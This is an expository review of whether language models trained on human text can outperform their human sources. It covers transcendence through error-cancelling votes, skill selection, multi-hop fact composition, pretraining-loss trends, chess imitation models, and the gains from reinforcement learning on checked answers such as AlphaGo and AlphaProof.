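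The models averaged 81% and the 171 neuroscientists averaged 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers counted only the fifth of answers to each question from the people who rated themselves most expert on it, 66% were right. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences containing the results, so they must have used the background and methods too. The researchers looked for signs that the models had memorised the papers and found none.

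In a follow-up, Luo and colleagues trained a model with 124 million parameters from scratch on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers, which would take a person about thirteen years to read at sixteen hours a day. The small model roughly matched the human experts. Similar models did about as well when the researchers reversed each paper's text, from last character to first, so what they had learned did not depend on reading as people do.

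BrainBench is fairly direct evidence for Yudkowsky's example of the results section, because the models forecast findings better than neuroscientists did. They passed Cunningham's weak test, which uses the average expert as the standard, but this does not show that they would beat the best neuroscientist on each topic. The success of such a small model also suggests that much of the skill comes from learning which findings are usual across thousands of papers that no one person has read. That skill is useful for planning experiments, but it would be least reliable for results that contradicted what the literature led people to expect.

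### Training only on text from before a discovery

It is hard to tell whether a model has discovered something itself if the discovery is already in its training text. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test that avoids this problem and would be a version of the Brahe example with real data. Developers would train a model only on text from before 1911, then see whether it could arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

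The difficulty of the test depends heavily on the cutoff date. By 1911 Einstein had already published the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same effects locally, Hermann Minkowski had combined space and time in a single geometry, and astronomers had known for half a century that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory. A model with this cutoff would start with several of the main clues, so an earlier date would make the test harder. The person asking the questions could also give the answer away. "Could gravity be the curvature of space and time?" is much easier to answer than "What is wrong with physics?"

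Researchers have begun to build models with early cutoffs. A team led from the University of Zurich released plans and sample answers for Ranke-4B, a family of four-billion-parameter models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. Each trains from scratch on about 80 billion tokens. The team wanted them mainly to study how people of the time wrote and thought. In 2026 Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released Talkie, a larger model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931.

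Talkie's training text included no computer programs, but it could write some very simple ones in Python after its developers gave it a few examples. In one case, given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter, it wrote the decoding function by changing an addition to a subtraction. That is a small step beyond its training text, and Talkie was far worse at programming than a similar model trained on modern web pages. The developers also had trouble keeping later knowledge out of the training text. An early version had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, probably because some documents had the wrong date or a modern introduction.

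When they announced their models, neither team reported a rediscovery of relativity, which would have been astonishing. Talkie's training set is less than a hundredth the size of Qwen3's, and there is even less text from before 1911. Failure at this scale is little evidence of what prediction could achieve with more data, but success would be strong evidence if no text from after the cutoff had leaked into the training set.

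### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

If predicting text can keep improving a model beyond human level, pretraining loss is worth tracking. Companies had rarely published it for their best models before November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist did so in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), partly to help companies agree on safety limits. Pachocki sees modern AI mainly as a way to harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

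The losses below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). They are average losses, also called log-perplexities, which OpenAI measured on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. The last column converts each loss into $e^{-\text{loss}}$, a kind of average of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next.

| Model or stage | Loss | Average probability of the right token |
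|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Start of groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Most of the fall in loss was recent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about three years at the first rate and between five and six months at the second. The ratio between the rates depends on how the lines are fitted, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten.

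The acceleration may partly reflect OpenAI's earlier difficulties. The loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart (Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied all the research accumulated in that time at once. If so, the new rate may not last. Anthropic's loss curve, published in December, somewhat supports this explanation. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

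People were already worse than small models at predicting web text in 2022, and models' loss has kept falling since. Whatever the cause, this fall is evidence that pretraining has not reached a ceiling. But Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, notes that loss measures prediction, not success at tasks. A model could get better at predicting a programmer's next line by learning the programmer's habits, without becoming able to write a better program.

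Loss is also only loosely related to ability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer stresses that pretraining loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models, which uses scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure that combines results from many tests.

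| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three had almost the same loss, but o1 and o3 went through large-scale reinforcement learning and scored far higher. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored below both o1 and o3. Kaplan concludes that a low loss tends to guarantee some minimum of ability but sets no maximum. The mathematical results that began at a loss of 0.76 are therefore hard to interpret, because the models that produced them had also gone through further training.

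Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to separate the two effects using 19 models with published parameters, all trained to reason at length before answering. Ivanov predicted each model's capability score from its base model's loss and its release date. Among models with the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. So about half of the progress came without any fall in loss, though the uncertainty range is 35% to 75%. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or other text, which partly answers a worry that OpenAI's figures look good only because newer models train on more code. The rest of the progress accompanied better prediction, which fits the view that pretraining still adds ability, but a correlation across 19 models can't show how much of the improvement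 better prediction caused.

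## When a model trained on many people outperforms the best of them

People who answer the same question often make different mistakes, so a model that has learned from all of them can make fewer mistakes than any of them. The forum post *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input* illustrates this with a contest that the scientist Francis Galton studied in 1906, where visitors to a fair guessed an ox's weight. The high and low guesses largely cancelled out, and the median of all 787 was 1,207 pounds, less than 1% above the ox's actual weight of 1,198.

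One reader of the post replied that human error might be mostly bias rather than noise. If everyone overestimates the ox's weight by 100 pounds, asking more people doesn't help. How much a model can outperform its sources by pooling them depends largely on which kind of error they make.

### Why exact imitation gives only the average

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when a model can beat the people it imitates. Suppose there are $k$ experts, and expert $i$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$ with probability $f_i(y|x)$. For each question in the training data, an expert picked at random supplies the answer. The data then follow the mixture

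$$\bar f(y|x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y|x)$$

A reward $r(x,y)$ measures how good an answer is, for instance 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. $R(f)$ is the average reward that $f$ earns on a set of test questions. If training produces the model $\hat f$, then "transcendence" means that

$$R(\hat f) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

In other words, the model scores higher than the best single expert, which is roughly Cunningham's strong grade of superhuman performance.

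Zhang and colleagues give the model unlimited data and let it represent any probabilities at all. Its loss is then lowest when it matches the mixture exactly, so $\hat f = \bar f$. Average reward is proportional to the probability of each answer, which means that the reward of a mixture is the average of the experts' rewards:

$$R(\hat f) = R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

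The argument that imitation limits a model to the level of its sources rests on the fact that an average can't be larger than the largest number in it. If three experts score 50%, 60% and 70%, a model that imitates all three perfectly would average 60%.

The proof makes two assumptions that often fail in practice. It assumes that the model draws its answers from the probabilities it has learned, without adjusting them, and that every expert is equally likely to answer every question.

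### How a low temperature turns the average into a vote

At a sampling temperature near zero, a model almost always gives its most likely answer. In a mixture of experts, that is the answer with the most support among them, so the output is in effect the result of a vote. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model can beat its best expert at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if always giving the most likely answer would beat that expert.

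In a hypothetical chess position with six legal moves, one of which is right, each expert plays the right move 50% of the time and each of the five wrong moves 10% of the time. A model that imitates them exactly is also right 50% of the time. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives the right move a probability of $0.25/(0.25 + 5 \times 0.01)$, or 83%. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always plays the right move.

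Now suppose that seven out of ten experts play the same tempting wrong move 70% of the time and the right move 30% of the time, while the other three play as before. The tempting move then has a probability of 52% in the mixture, and the right move has 36%.

| Temperature | Right move, errors scattered | Right move, most experts share an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 32% |
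| 0.25 | 99% | 19% |
| near 0 | 100% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature now makes the model worse. It is never right, while the three experts who avoid the trap are still right half the time.

When errors are scattered, the method can work without a crowd. Zhang and colleagues prove that it works for data from a single expert who plays the best move except when choosing at random. A crowd helps further when its members are usually wrong but make different mistakes. Suppose two players each find the right move 40% of the time, and otherwise one makes mistake A and the other makes mistake B. At a low temperature, a model trained on either player alone would always make that player's mistake. A model trained on both in equal parts would give the right move a probability of 40% and each mistake 30%, so it would play the right move. Zhang and Malach (2024) explain the effect with a similar example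 in a blog post also called *Transcendence*.

A low temperature also removes good answers that are rare. If one player in twenty sees a brilliant sacrifice and the others choose a safe move, the model will choose the safe move too. Voting works best when most people know what to do but sometimes make mistakes, and it works badly when progress depends on one person noticing what everyone else missed. A comment on the forum post about Galton mentions a venture capital firm that refused to invest in any company all its partners liked.

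### Chess models trained on weak players

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory by training small chess models, each with 50 million parameters, on games from the website Lichess. Each model trained only on games by players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500 (the site's average is about 1500). Each game was a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and the models learned to predict the next character. The training data did not include board positions, the rules or the players' ratings.

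The researchers measured each model's strength by having it play 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to three of its weaker levels. A model lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, well above any player whose games they had learned from. They did not exceed those players at a temperature of 1, and the model capped at 1500 did not exceed the players it had learned from at any temperature.

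The researchers analyzed 100 games by the model with the lowest cap. Compared with a temperature of 1, near-zero temperature raised its estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, from 37.8% to just under 40%. The improvement was much larger in a few positions. This fits how weak players lose, since they may play sensibly for most of a game and then blunder at a critical moment, but different players blunder in different places.

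Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model gained nothing because its data was less varied. They used entropy to measure how widely players' choices of move were spread in common positions, and found less spread in the games with higher caps. They suggest that a 1000 player resembles a 1500 player who makes random slips, but that a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player who makes them. The 1500 player's remaining mistakes may come from gaps in understanding that other players at that level probably share.

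This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Most positions after about move 16 occur only once in the data, so the researchers could measure variety only in openings, the start of the middlegame and endgames. All three models also ended up rated near 1500, so perhaps a network this small can't play much better than that without seeing the board. The gain from training on weak players is easier to believe because Maia 1, the chess model Zhang and Malach took the idea from, showed it too. Maia 1 has a different design and plays at about 1500, though it was trained on players rated 1100 to 1200.

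Two chess models from 2026 support the explanation that mistakes cancel out. *Otter* (2026) describes a model that predicts the moves of players at each level. Even when a player makes a serious mistake, the model's most probable move is usually sensible, because any particular blunder is rare. *CHSM8* (2026) describes further training of a chess model to imitate 14 individual players. The version that imitated Nakamura, one of the world's strongest players, improved the most at predicting its player's moves, but its rating dropped from 1890 to 1850. The drop is small, but it counts against the idea that imitating a great player more closely makes a model stronger. A grandmaster's moves depend on calculation that the model may be unable to do.

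### When everyone makes the same mistake

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if voters are right more than half the time and make their mistakes independently, a large enough majority is almost certain to be right. When mistakes are correlated, each extra voter adds less. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of voting among a model's repeated attempts at competition mathematics, gives a formula for the number of independent votes that $N$ correlated ones are worth:

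$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the average correlation between two voters' errors. At a correlation of 0.3, eight votes are worth about 2.6 independent ones, and a million are worth about 3.3. The same arithmetic applies to people, so if writers' errors are correlated at 0.3, adding millions more writers barely improves the vote.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how much shared errors can weaken a majority vote. It tested 15 language models, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The models had probably learned from much of the same text, so human lawyers might make more varied mistakes.

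The same problem occurs within a single model. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested small language models by taking up to 64 answers to each hard science question and choosing the most common. When a model's likeliest answer was wrong, taking more samples made that answer more likely to win, and this happened on most of the problems. The level of agreement among the first few answers did not predict which questions were safe to vote on.

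### Learning most from the people who know

A model can avoid a mistake that many people make if those people write less about the subject than the people who don't make it. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this "skill selection" and uses "skill denoising" for the cancelling out of mistakes.

Selection works by dropping the assumption that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. The mixture becomes

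$$\bar f(y|x) = \sum_i g(i|x)\, f_i(y|x)$$

where $g(i|x)$ is the share of the text about $x$ that expert $i$ writes. For example, suppose a lawyer is right on 90% of legal questions and 50% of questions about cryptography, and a cryptographer is the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds, each scores 70%. The model's score depends on who writes about what.

| Share of each subject's text written by its expert | Model's score at temperature 1 |
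|---|---|
| 80% | 82% |
| 50% | 70% |
| 20% | 58% |

The model beats both people in the first row, even without a lower temperature. In the last row, where each person mostly writes about the other's subject, it does worse than either.

Abreu and colleagues prove a general condition for two experts, $a$ and $b$. Let $r_a(x)$ and $r_b(x)$ be their average rewards on question $x$. A model that matches the mixture scores higher than $a$ only if

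$$E_x\left[g(b|x)\,(r_b(x) - r_a(x))\right] > 0$$

and higher than $b$ only if the same holds with $a$ and $b$ swapped. Adding the two inequalities gives the condition:

$$E_x\left[(r_a(x) - r_b(x))\,(g(a|x) - g(b|x))\right] > 0$$

So on average, each expert must write more where they are better. In the first row of the table, the left side is $0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24$. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If the lawyer were better at everything and wrote more about everything, the condition would hold, but the mixture would still score below the lawyer.

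People mostly write about what they know, which is probably a large part of why language models are useful. But Cunningham points out that the people who write most about astrology or conspiracy theories tend to be less accurate than people who don't write about them. A model that selects by volume of text will therefore sound like an astrologer when asked about astrology.

### A test with invented facts

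This is hard to study on real text because nobody knows exactly what each writer knew. Abreu and colleagues instead built an artificial world from a network of facts in Wikidata, an online database. They replaced the names with invented ones so that no model could have seen the facts before. The world contained about 25,000 people, places and things, connected by 54,500 facts such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is Galadron Abyss."

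They then created simulated experts, each with a copy of the network in which some facts were correct and others contained a wrong name. The experts wrote short paragraphs, and the researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, on these paragraphs. To test the model, they gave it the start of a sentence about each fact and checked whether it supplied the right ending.

In the test of denoising, each expert had a random share of the correct facts and random errors elsewhere. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts, the model got over 80% right at near-zero temperature. Typically, about 20 experts gave the right answer to a question, while the other 80 spread their answers over many wrong ones. At temperature 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to 20%, as the proof about exact imitation predicts. The experiment shows how powerful voting can be under ideal conditions, but real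 text is much less favourable because people often copy errors from one another.

For selection, they divided the facts into 5,000 subject areas and gave experts different strengths. If an expert had a fraction $s$ of an area's facts right, they wrote down each fact in it with probability

$$p = \alpha s + (1 - \alpha)$$

At $\alpha = 1$, experts never write about areas where they know nothing. At $\alpha = 0.8$, they include a fact from such an area 20% of the time, compared with 100% for an area they know completely. Accuracy rose with $\alpha$, and with enough experts the model came close to perfect accuracy even when each knew only 1% of the facts. The researchers tried only values from 0.8 to 1, so all their experts were fairly disciplined about staying within their subject.

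### Combining what different people know

Sometimes no single writer knows the answer to a question, but two writers each know half of it. Suppose one expert knows that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another knows that Morrathis Voidstrider governs Galadron Abyss. Neither can say who governs the place where Glimmerhold died. Abreu and colleagues use the term "skill generalization" for the ability to answer such two-hop questions, which require looking up one fact and using it to look up another.

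A larger model, with a billion parameters, learned the single facts almost perfectly after training on all of them and on 80,000 two-hop examples in which one expert knew both halves. On new questions that combined two experts' knowledge, it got 34% right, compared with 20% for guessing the most common answer of the right type. Writing the single facts in more varied ways raised this to 37%. When the model could write down the intermediate step before answering, it got over 60%. Writing that step, such as "Galadron Abyss", splits the question into two lookups, each of which at least one expert could do.

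Abreu and colleagues offer a theory of why a model should learn to combine facts. It can answer the training questions by memorising every two-hop answer, or by storing only the single facts and a general rule for joining them. The rule is the simpler solution once the two-hop examples outnumber the single facts by enough to offset the rule's own fixed complexity. Their experiment had 80,000 examples and 54,500 facts, so the model should have learned the rule unless it was very complex. But the model got only about a third of the new questions right, so real training seems to favour simple solutions less reliably than the theory assumes.

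Experiments in 2026 confirmed that this weakness is hard to fix. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained models that recalled 97% of single facts about invented people but failed to combine them. Adding combined facts to the training text, which they tried in nine ways, helped with new questions about the people in those additions but never with questions about anyone else. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found that standard models answered almost no two-hop questions if the linking name had not appeared in any two-hop training example. A new design that fed the linking name back into the network could answer nearly all of them, but only when training rewarded the final answer alone. When the model had to predict every token, as in ordinary pretraining, its accuracy rose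 and then fell.

In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), even 8-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens could not reliably beat guessing on a very simple question. It gave three people's birth years, named another person born in the same year as each, and asked when one of those others was born.

The largest models do much better. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt tested models on questions that combine real facts, without letting them write out any steps. One question was which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died (86, so the answer is radon). GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-hop questions right, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. Gemini 3 Pro got 34% of the three-hop questions right, and every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions.

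By September 2026 the limit had risen again. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without written steps*, Subramani estimated that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could manage four or five hops without writing them out, compared with two or three for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In one question, the model had to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in the surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Astra was right every time and Sol 30% of the time. Astra's accuracy fell to 70% when the question described Belgrade only as the last national capital down the Danube. It fell to 20% when the Danube was in turn described only as the longest river through Einstein's birthplace. The test was informal and had 24 questions. Subramani suspects that Astra benefits from a design that passes information through the same layers more than once, giving it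 several chances to look up a fact.

These results are good evidence that language models can combine facts without writing out their reasoning, though small models still mostly can't. The limit matters less in practice because current models usually do write out their reasoning, which lets them combine facts from many writers as a person does when making notes.

### Five mechanisms and four grades

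Cunningham lists five ways an imitator can outperform people, including the three that Abreu and colleagues studied under other names. The five ways differ in how high a grade of superhuman performance they allow.

| Cunningham's mechanism | How it helps | Abreu and colleagues' term | Grades it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | different mistakes cancel | denoising | weak, medium, strong |
| Specialization | each subject's experts supply most of the text | selection | weak, medium, strong |
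| Interpolation | the model combines knowledge from several people | generalization | all four |
| Priors | the model's assumptions fit the world better than people's | none | all four |
| Tacit knowledge | the model uses judgement that people can't put into words | none | all four |

The top grade, super-strong, compares the model with whoever does best on each question. Cancelling noise is rarely enough to beat that person. If 100 people make unbiased guesses with a typical error of 10, their average has a typical error of about 1, but the closest individual guess is usually within about 0.1. Specialization can't produce a super-strong model either, because a model that always copied the right expert would only match that expert.

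Cunningham uses a small algebraic model to show that interpolation can outperform the best person in the training data. In a concrete version, two captains sail the same ship along the same route. The trip takes 10 hours in neutral conditions. The current adds or subtracts 3 hours, and the wind adds or subtracts 2.

| | Against the wind | With the wind |
|---|---|---|
| Against the current | 15 hours (both captains) | 11 hours (second captain) |
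| With the current | 9 hours (first captain) | never tried |

The first captain has learned the effect of the current, and the second the effect of the wind. Neither can be sure how long the trip takes with both behind them, but a model that has read both logbooks can calculate $9 + 11 - 15 = 5$ hours. This is correct only if the two effects add up. If they don't, the model will be wrong, and no captain will have the experience to correct it.

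Cunningham gives the example of translating between two languages when no one person speaks both. GPT-3 answered questions fairly well in Catalan, which made up only 0.02% of its training text, so it could presumably give answers in Catalan that no Catalan speaker knew. No individual writer had these abilities, although a team with the right members would.

A model with better priors finds a pattern that people have missed in their own observations, as with Brahe's planets. Cunningham notes that getting this knowledge out of the model may depend on how one asks. The question "Where will Venus be on June 16?" prompts the answer an astronomer of the time would give, while a text that begins "On June 16 Venus was observed to be" prompts a prediction of where Venus actually appeared, which could be more accurate. In 2023 Cunningham knew of no clear case of a language model beating people this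 way. The nearest evidence was the decades-old finding that simple statistical formulas predicted outcomes better than experts when there were only a few numbers to consider, such as a handful of test results for a patient.

Tacit knowledge helps a model outperform people because people are often better at recognising good work than at producing it. Someone may know that a summary is clear without being able to write one as good. A model can learn these judgements and then search for a text that scores well on them. In one experiment, people preferred a summary by a model trained on human ratings over one written by a person 70% of the time. Cunningham is cautious about the result because the human writers may not have been aiming for what the raters wanted. Training on ratings also goes beyond imitating human text.

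### From combining facts to long reasoning

Nothing in these experiments required a chain of reasoning far beyond what the sources could do. The chess models found moves that many weak players would also have found when playing well. The models in the invented world recalled facts that somebody had written down or combined two such facts. Zhang and colleagues state that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise. Abreu and colleagues leave "skill discovery" outside their three categories. As of 2023, Cunningham had not found a clear question that a language model could answer accurately and no person could.

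But there is no sharp line between combining known facts and discovering something new. A mathematical proof is also a combination of known steps, and a great proof is hard to find because it has so many steps and there are so many ways to choose them. If a model could join thousands of steps reliably, it could prove things that nobody had come close to proving.

Imitation's greatest weakness is reliability. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake, and about a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000. Cunningham mentions a related problem, in which an imitator's early mistakes lead it into situations its sources never faced, leaving it no good example to follow. To get through a long argument, a model has to notice a bad step and go back, but published text contains few examples of people doing that.

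## What learning from checked answers adds to human text

A machine that attempts problems itself produces many of the failures that published text leaves out, and a reliable check separates them from the successes. Some researchers therefore see human text as a starting point and expect superhuman ability to come from trial and error.

### The case for learning from experience

Silver and Sutton (2025) give the best-known statement of this view in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They accept that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, but doubt that it can produce superhuman intelligence across many important subjects. They point out that good new text is running short and that no text contains a theorem nobody has thought of. A fixed method of generating more data soon stops helping as the model improves, whereas the model's own attempts improve with it.

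Silver and Sutton also object to training a model on people's opinions of its answers. If an expert scores cake recipes before anyone bakes them, the model is rewarded for recipes that look good to experts and cannot discover a better one that experts underrate. A "grounded" reward measures what happens, such as whether the people who eat the cake like it.

Sutton took a harder line in September 2025, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Richard Sutton*. He said that language models have no goal, because predicting tokens does nothing to change the world, and no ground truth, because nothing in their training defines the right thing to say. Patel replied that models had just performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and so seemed to have the goal of getting problems right. Sutton agreed that a model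 can have the goal of finding a proof. But he thought mathematics was a special case, because a machine can compute what follows from axioms but has to learn from experience how the physical world responds to its actions.

Sutton's criticism fits a base model fairly well, since its only standard of correctness is what people wrote, but it doesn't fit a model trained on checked answers, which has a goal (passing the check) and a ground truth (the result). Patel thought human text was a good foundation because it lets a model get some answers right early on, which training can then build on. Sutton replied that methods relying on human knowledge have always eventually lost to methods that learn from experience and computation.

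### AlphaGo, with and without human games

The board game Go gives Sutton's view its clearest support. DeepMind began AlphaGo by training a neural network on about 30 million positions from strong players' online games, until it could predict their next move 57% of the time. The network then played against earlier versions of itself, and training made it more likely to play the moves from games it won. After this, it won more than 80% of its games against the network that had only imitated people. A second network learned to estimate who was winning, and a search program used both networks to look ahead. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. AlphaGo estimated that a human would play one of its most admired moves only about once in 10,000 times.

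AlphaGo Zero, released in 2017, used no human games and started with random moves. To choose each move, a search program used the network to explore possible continuations. Training then adjusted the network to give higher probability to the moves the search had chosen and to predict the winner. Each improvement in the network made the next search better. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none.

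DeepMind also trained a similar network on human games for comparison. That network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within a day. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* cites the two programs as evidence that human data is not the key limitation. That is certainly true of Go, where human games turned out to be unnecessary.

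But Go suits this method unusually well. A computer can simulate the game perfectly, the rules determine who has won, and a program playing itself always has an opponent of equal strength. Even random play produces a winner, so the program can learn from its first game. A program that wrote random tokens would almost never produce a correct proof, so it would have almost no successes to learn from.

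Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a language model has vastly more possible outputs than a Go program has moves, so it needs pretraining to make early successes likely enough to find. They add that this has a drawback, because a pretrained model mostly tries the kinds of solution it learned in pretraining.

### How the training works

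Reinforcement learning on checked answers repeats a short cycle:

1. The model writes several attempts at a problem, including its reasoning.
2. A verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
3. The training program compares each reward with the average for that problem.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters to make above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely.
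5. The updated model moves on to more problems.

In a common version of the method, called GRPO, attempt $i$ gets the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, $\bar r$ the average reward in the group and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. If two of eight attempts pass, each success gets a weight of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The weight applies to every token in the attempt, including any useless steps on the way to a right answer, so it takes many attempts to learn which steps helped.

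If all eight attempts fail, every weight is zero. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will have at least one success in about 8% of groups of eight. If it solves the problem once in a million attempts, only about one group in 125,000 will contain a success. Human text matters here because it makes successes frequent enough for the model to learn from them.

A low sampling temperature reinforces a mistake that most of a model's sources share, but training with a check reinforces the right answer even if it is in the minority. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) tested the difference on three small models in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*. Training the models to give their most probable answers more often produced limited gains in mathematics, while adding a reward for correct answers produced more reliable improvement.

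In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on checked answers without first fine-tuning it on human-written solutions. The model's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%, and its reasoning grew much longer during training without any instruction to write more.

### AlphaProof and Lean

DeepMind's AlphaProof applied AlphaGo Zero's approach to mathematics, with Lean in place of the rules of Go. Lean keeps a list of goals still to be proved. AlphaProof proposes a step, and Lean either rejects it or returns an updated list. For example, to prove that the first $n$ odd numbers add up to $n^2$, AlphaProof might propose induction. Lean would then return two goals, to prove the statement for $n = 0$ and to prove that if it holds for $n$, it holds for $n+1$. The second reduces to $n^2 + (2n+1) = (n+1)^2$. When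 no goals are left, the proof is complete, and training makes AlphaProof more likely to propose the steps that led to it.

According to Silver and Sutton, AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated another 100 million by interacting with Lean. Many of its practice problems came from a program that translated ordinary mathematics into Lean. Some translations were wrong, but this did little harm because AlphaProof could still learn from a correct proof of a mistranslated statement.

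At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate geometry program solved a fourth, and the combined score was equivalent to a silver medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants get nine hours in total. AlphaProof is good evidence that a system can learn far more proofs than people have given it, as long as something reliable checks them.

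### Whether training creates new ability

Critics of this kind of training think it mostly makes a language model better at using abilities it already has. To test this, researchers give the model many attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each attempt has a $p = 1\%$ chance of success, at least one of 256 attempts succeeds about 92% of the time. If $p$ is one in a million, that falls to about 0.03%. A high pass@256 therefore shows that a model can solve a problem occasionally, even if it usually fails.

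Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256, as in this invented example with two problems:

| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A in one attempt | 10% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem B in one attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 6% | 45% |
| Average pass@256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model is much more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it has lost the ability to solve problem B.

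Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics problems, programming tasks and questions about images. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, an Alibaba model, on 2,000 competition problems.

| | Base model | After 150 training steps | After 450 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New competition problems, pass@1 | 10.2% | 25.1% | 28.3% |
| New competition problems, pass@256 | 69.1% | 68.3% | 63.9% |
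| MATH500 (an easier test), pass@1 | 34.5% | 74.4% | 76.3% |
| MATH500, pass@256 | 96.2% | 97.2% | 95.4% |

On a separate set of 30 competition problems, the base model solved 23 given enough attempts. A trained version solved 19, all among the 23. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on six of the hardest problems it had solved and found at least one sound solution for five of them, so lucky guesses don't seem to explain its successes. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning scored higher than it had before that training, however many attempts it was given.

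Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found one reason why checked answers can help so much without adding anything new. They taught small models to do arithmetic with disguised digits. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations, and others for the unknown starting number. On longer problems, models that had learned only to work forwards levelled off at about 60%, and those that had learned only to work backwards at about 50%. A model that had learned both methods learned during training which to use for each kind of problem and got at least 95% right, but none of the models invented a new method.

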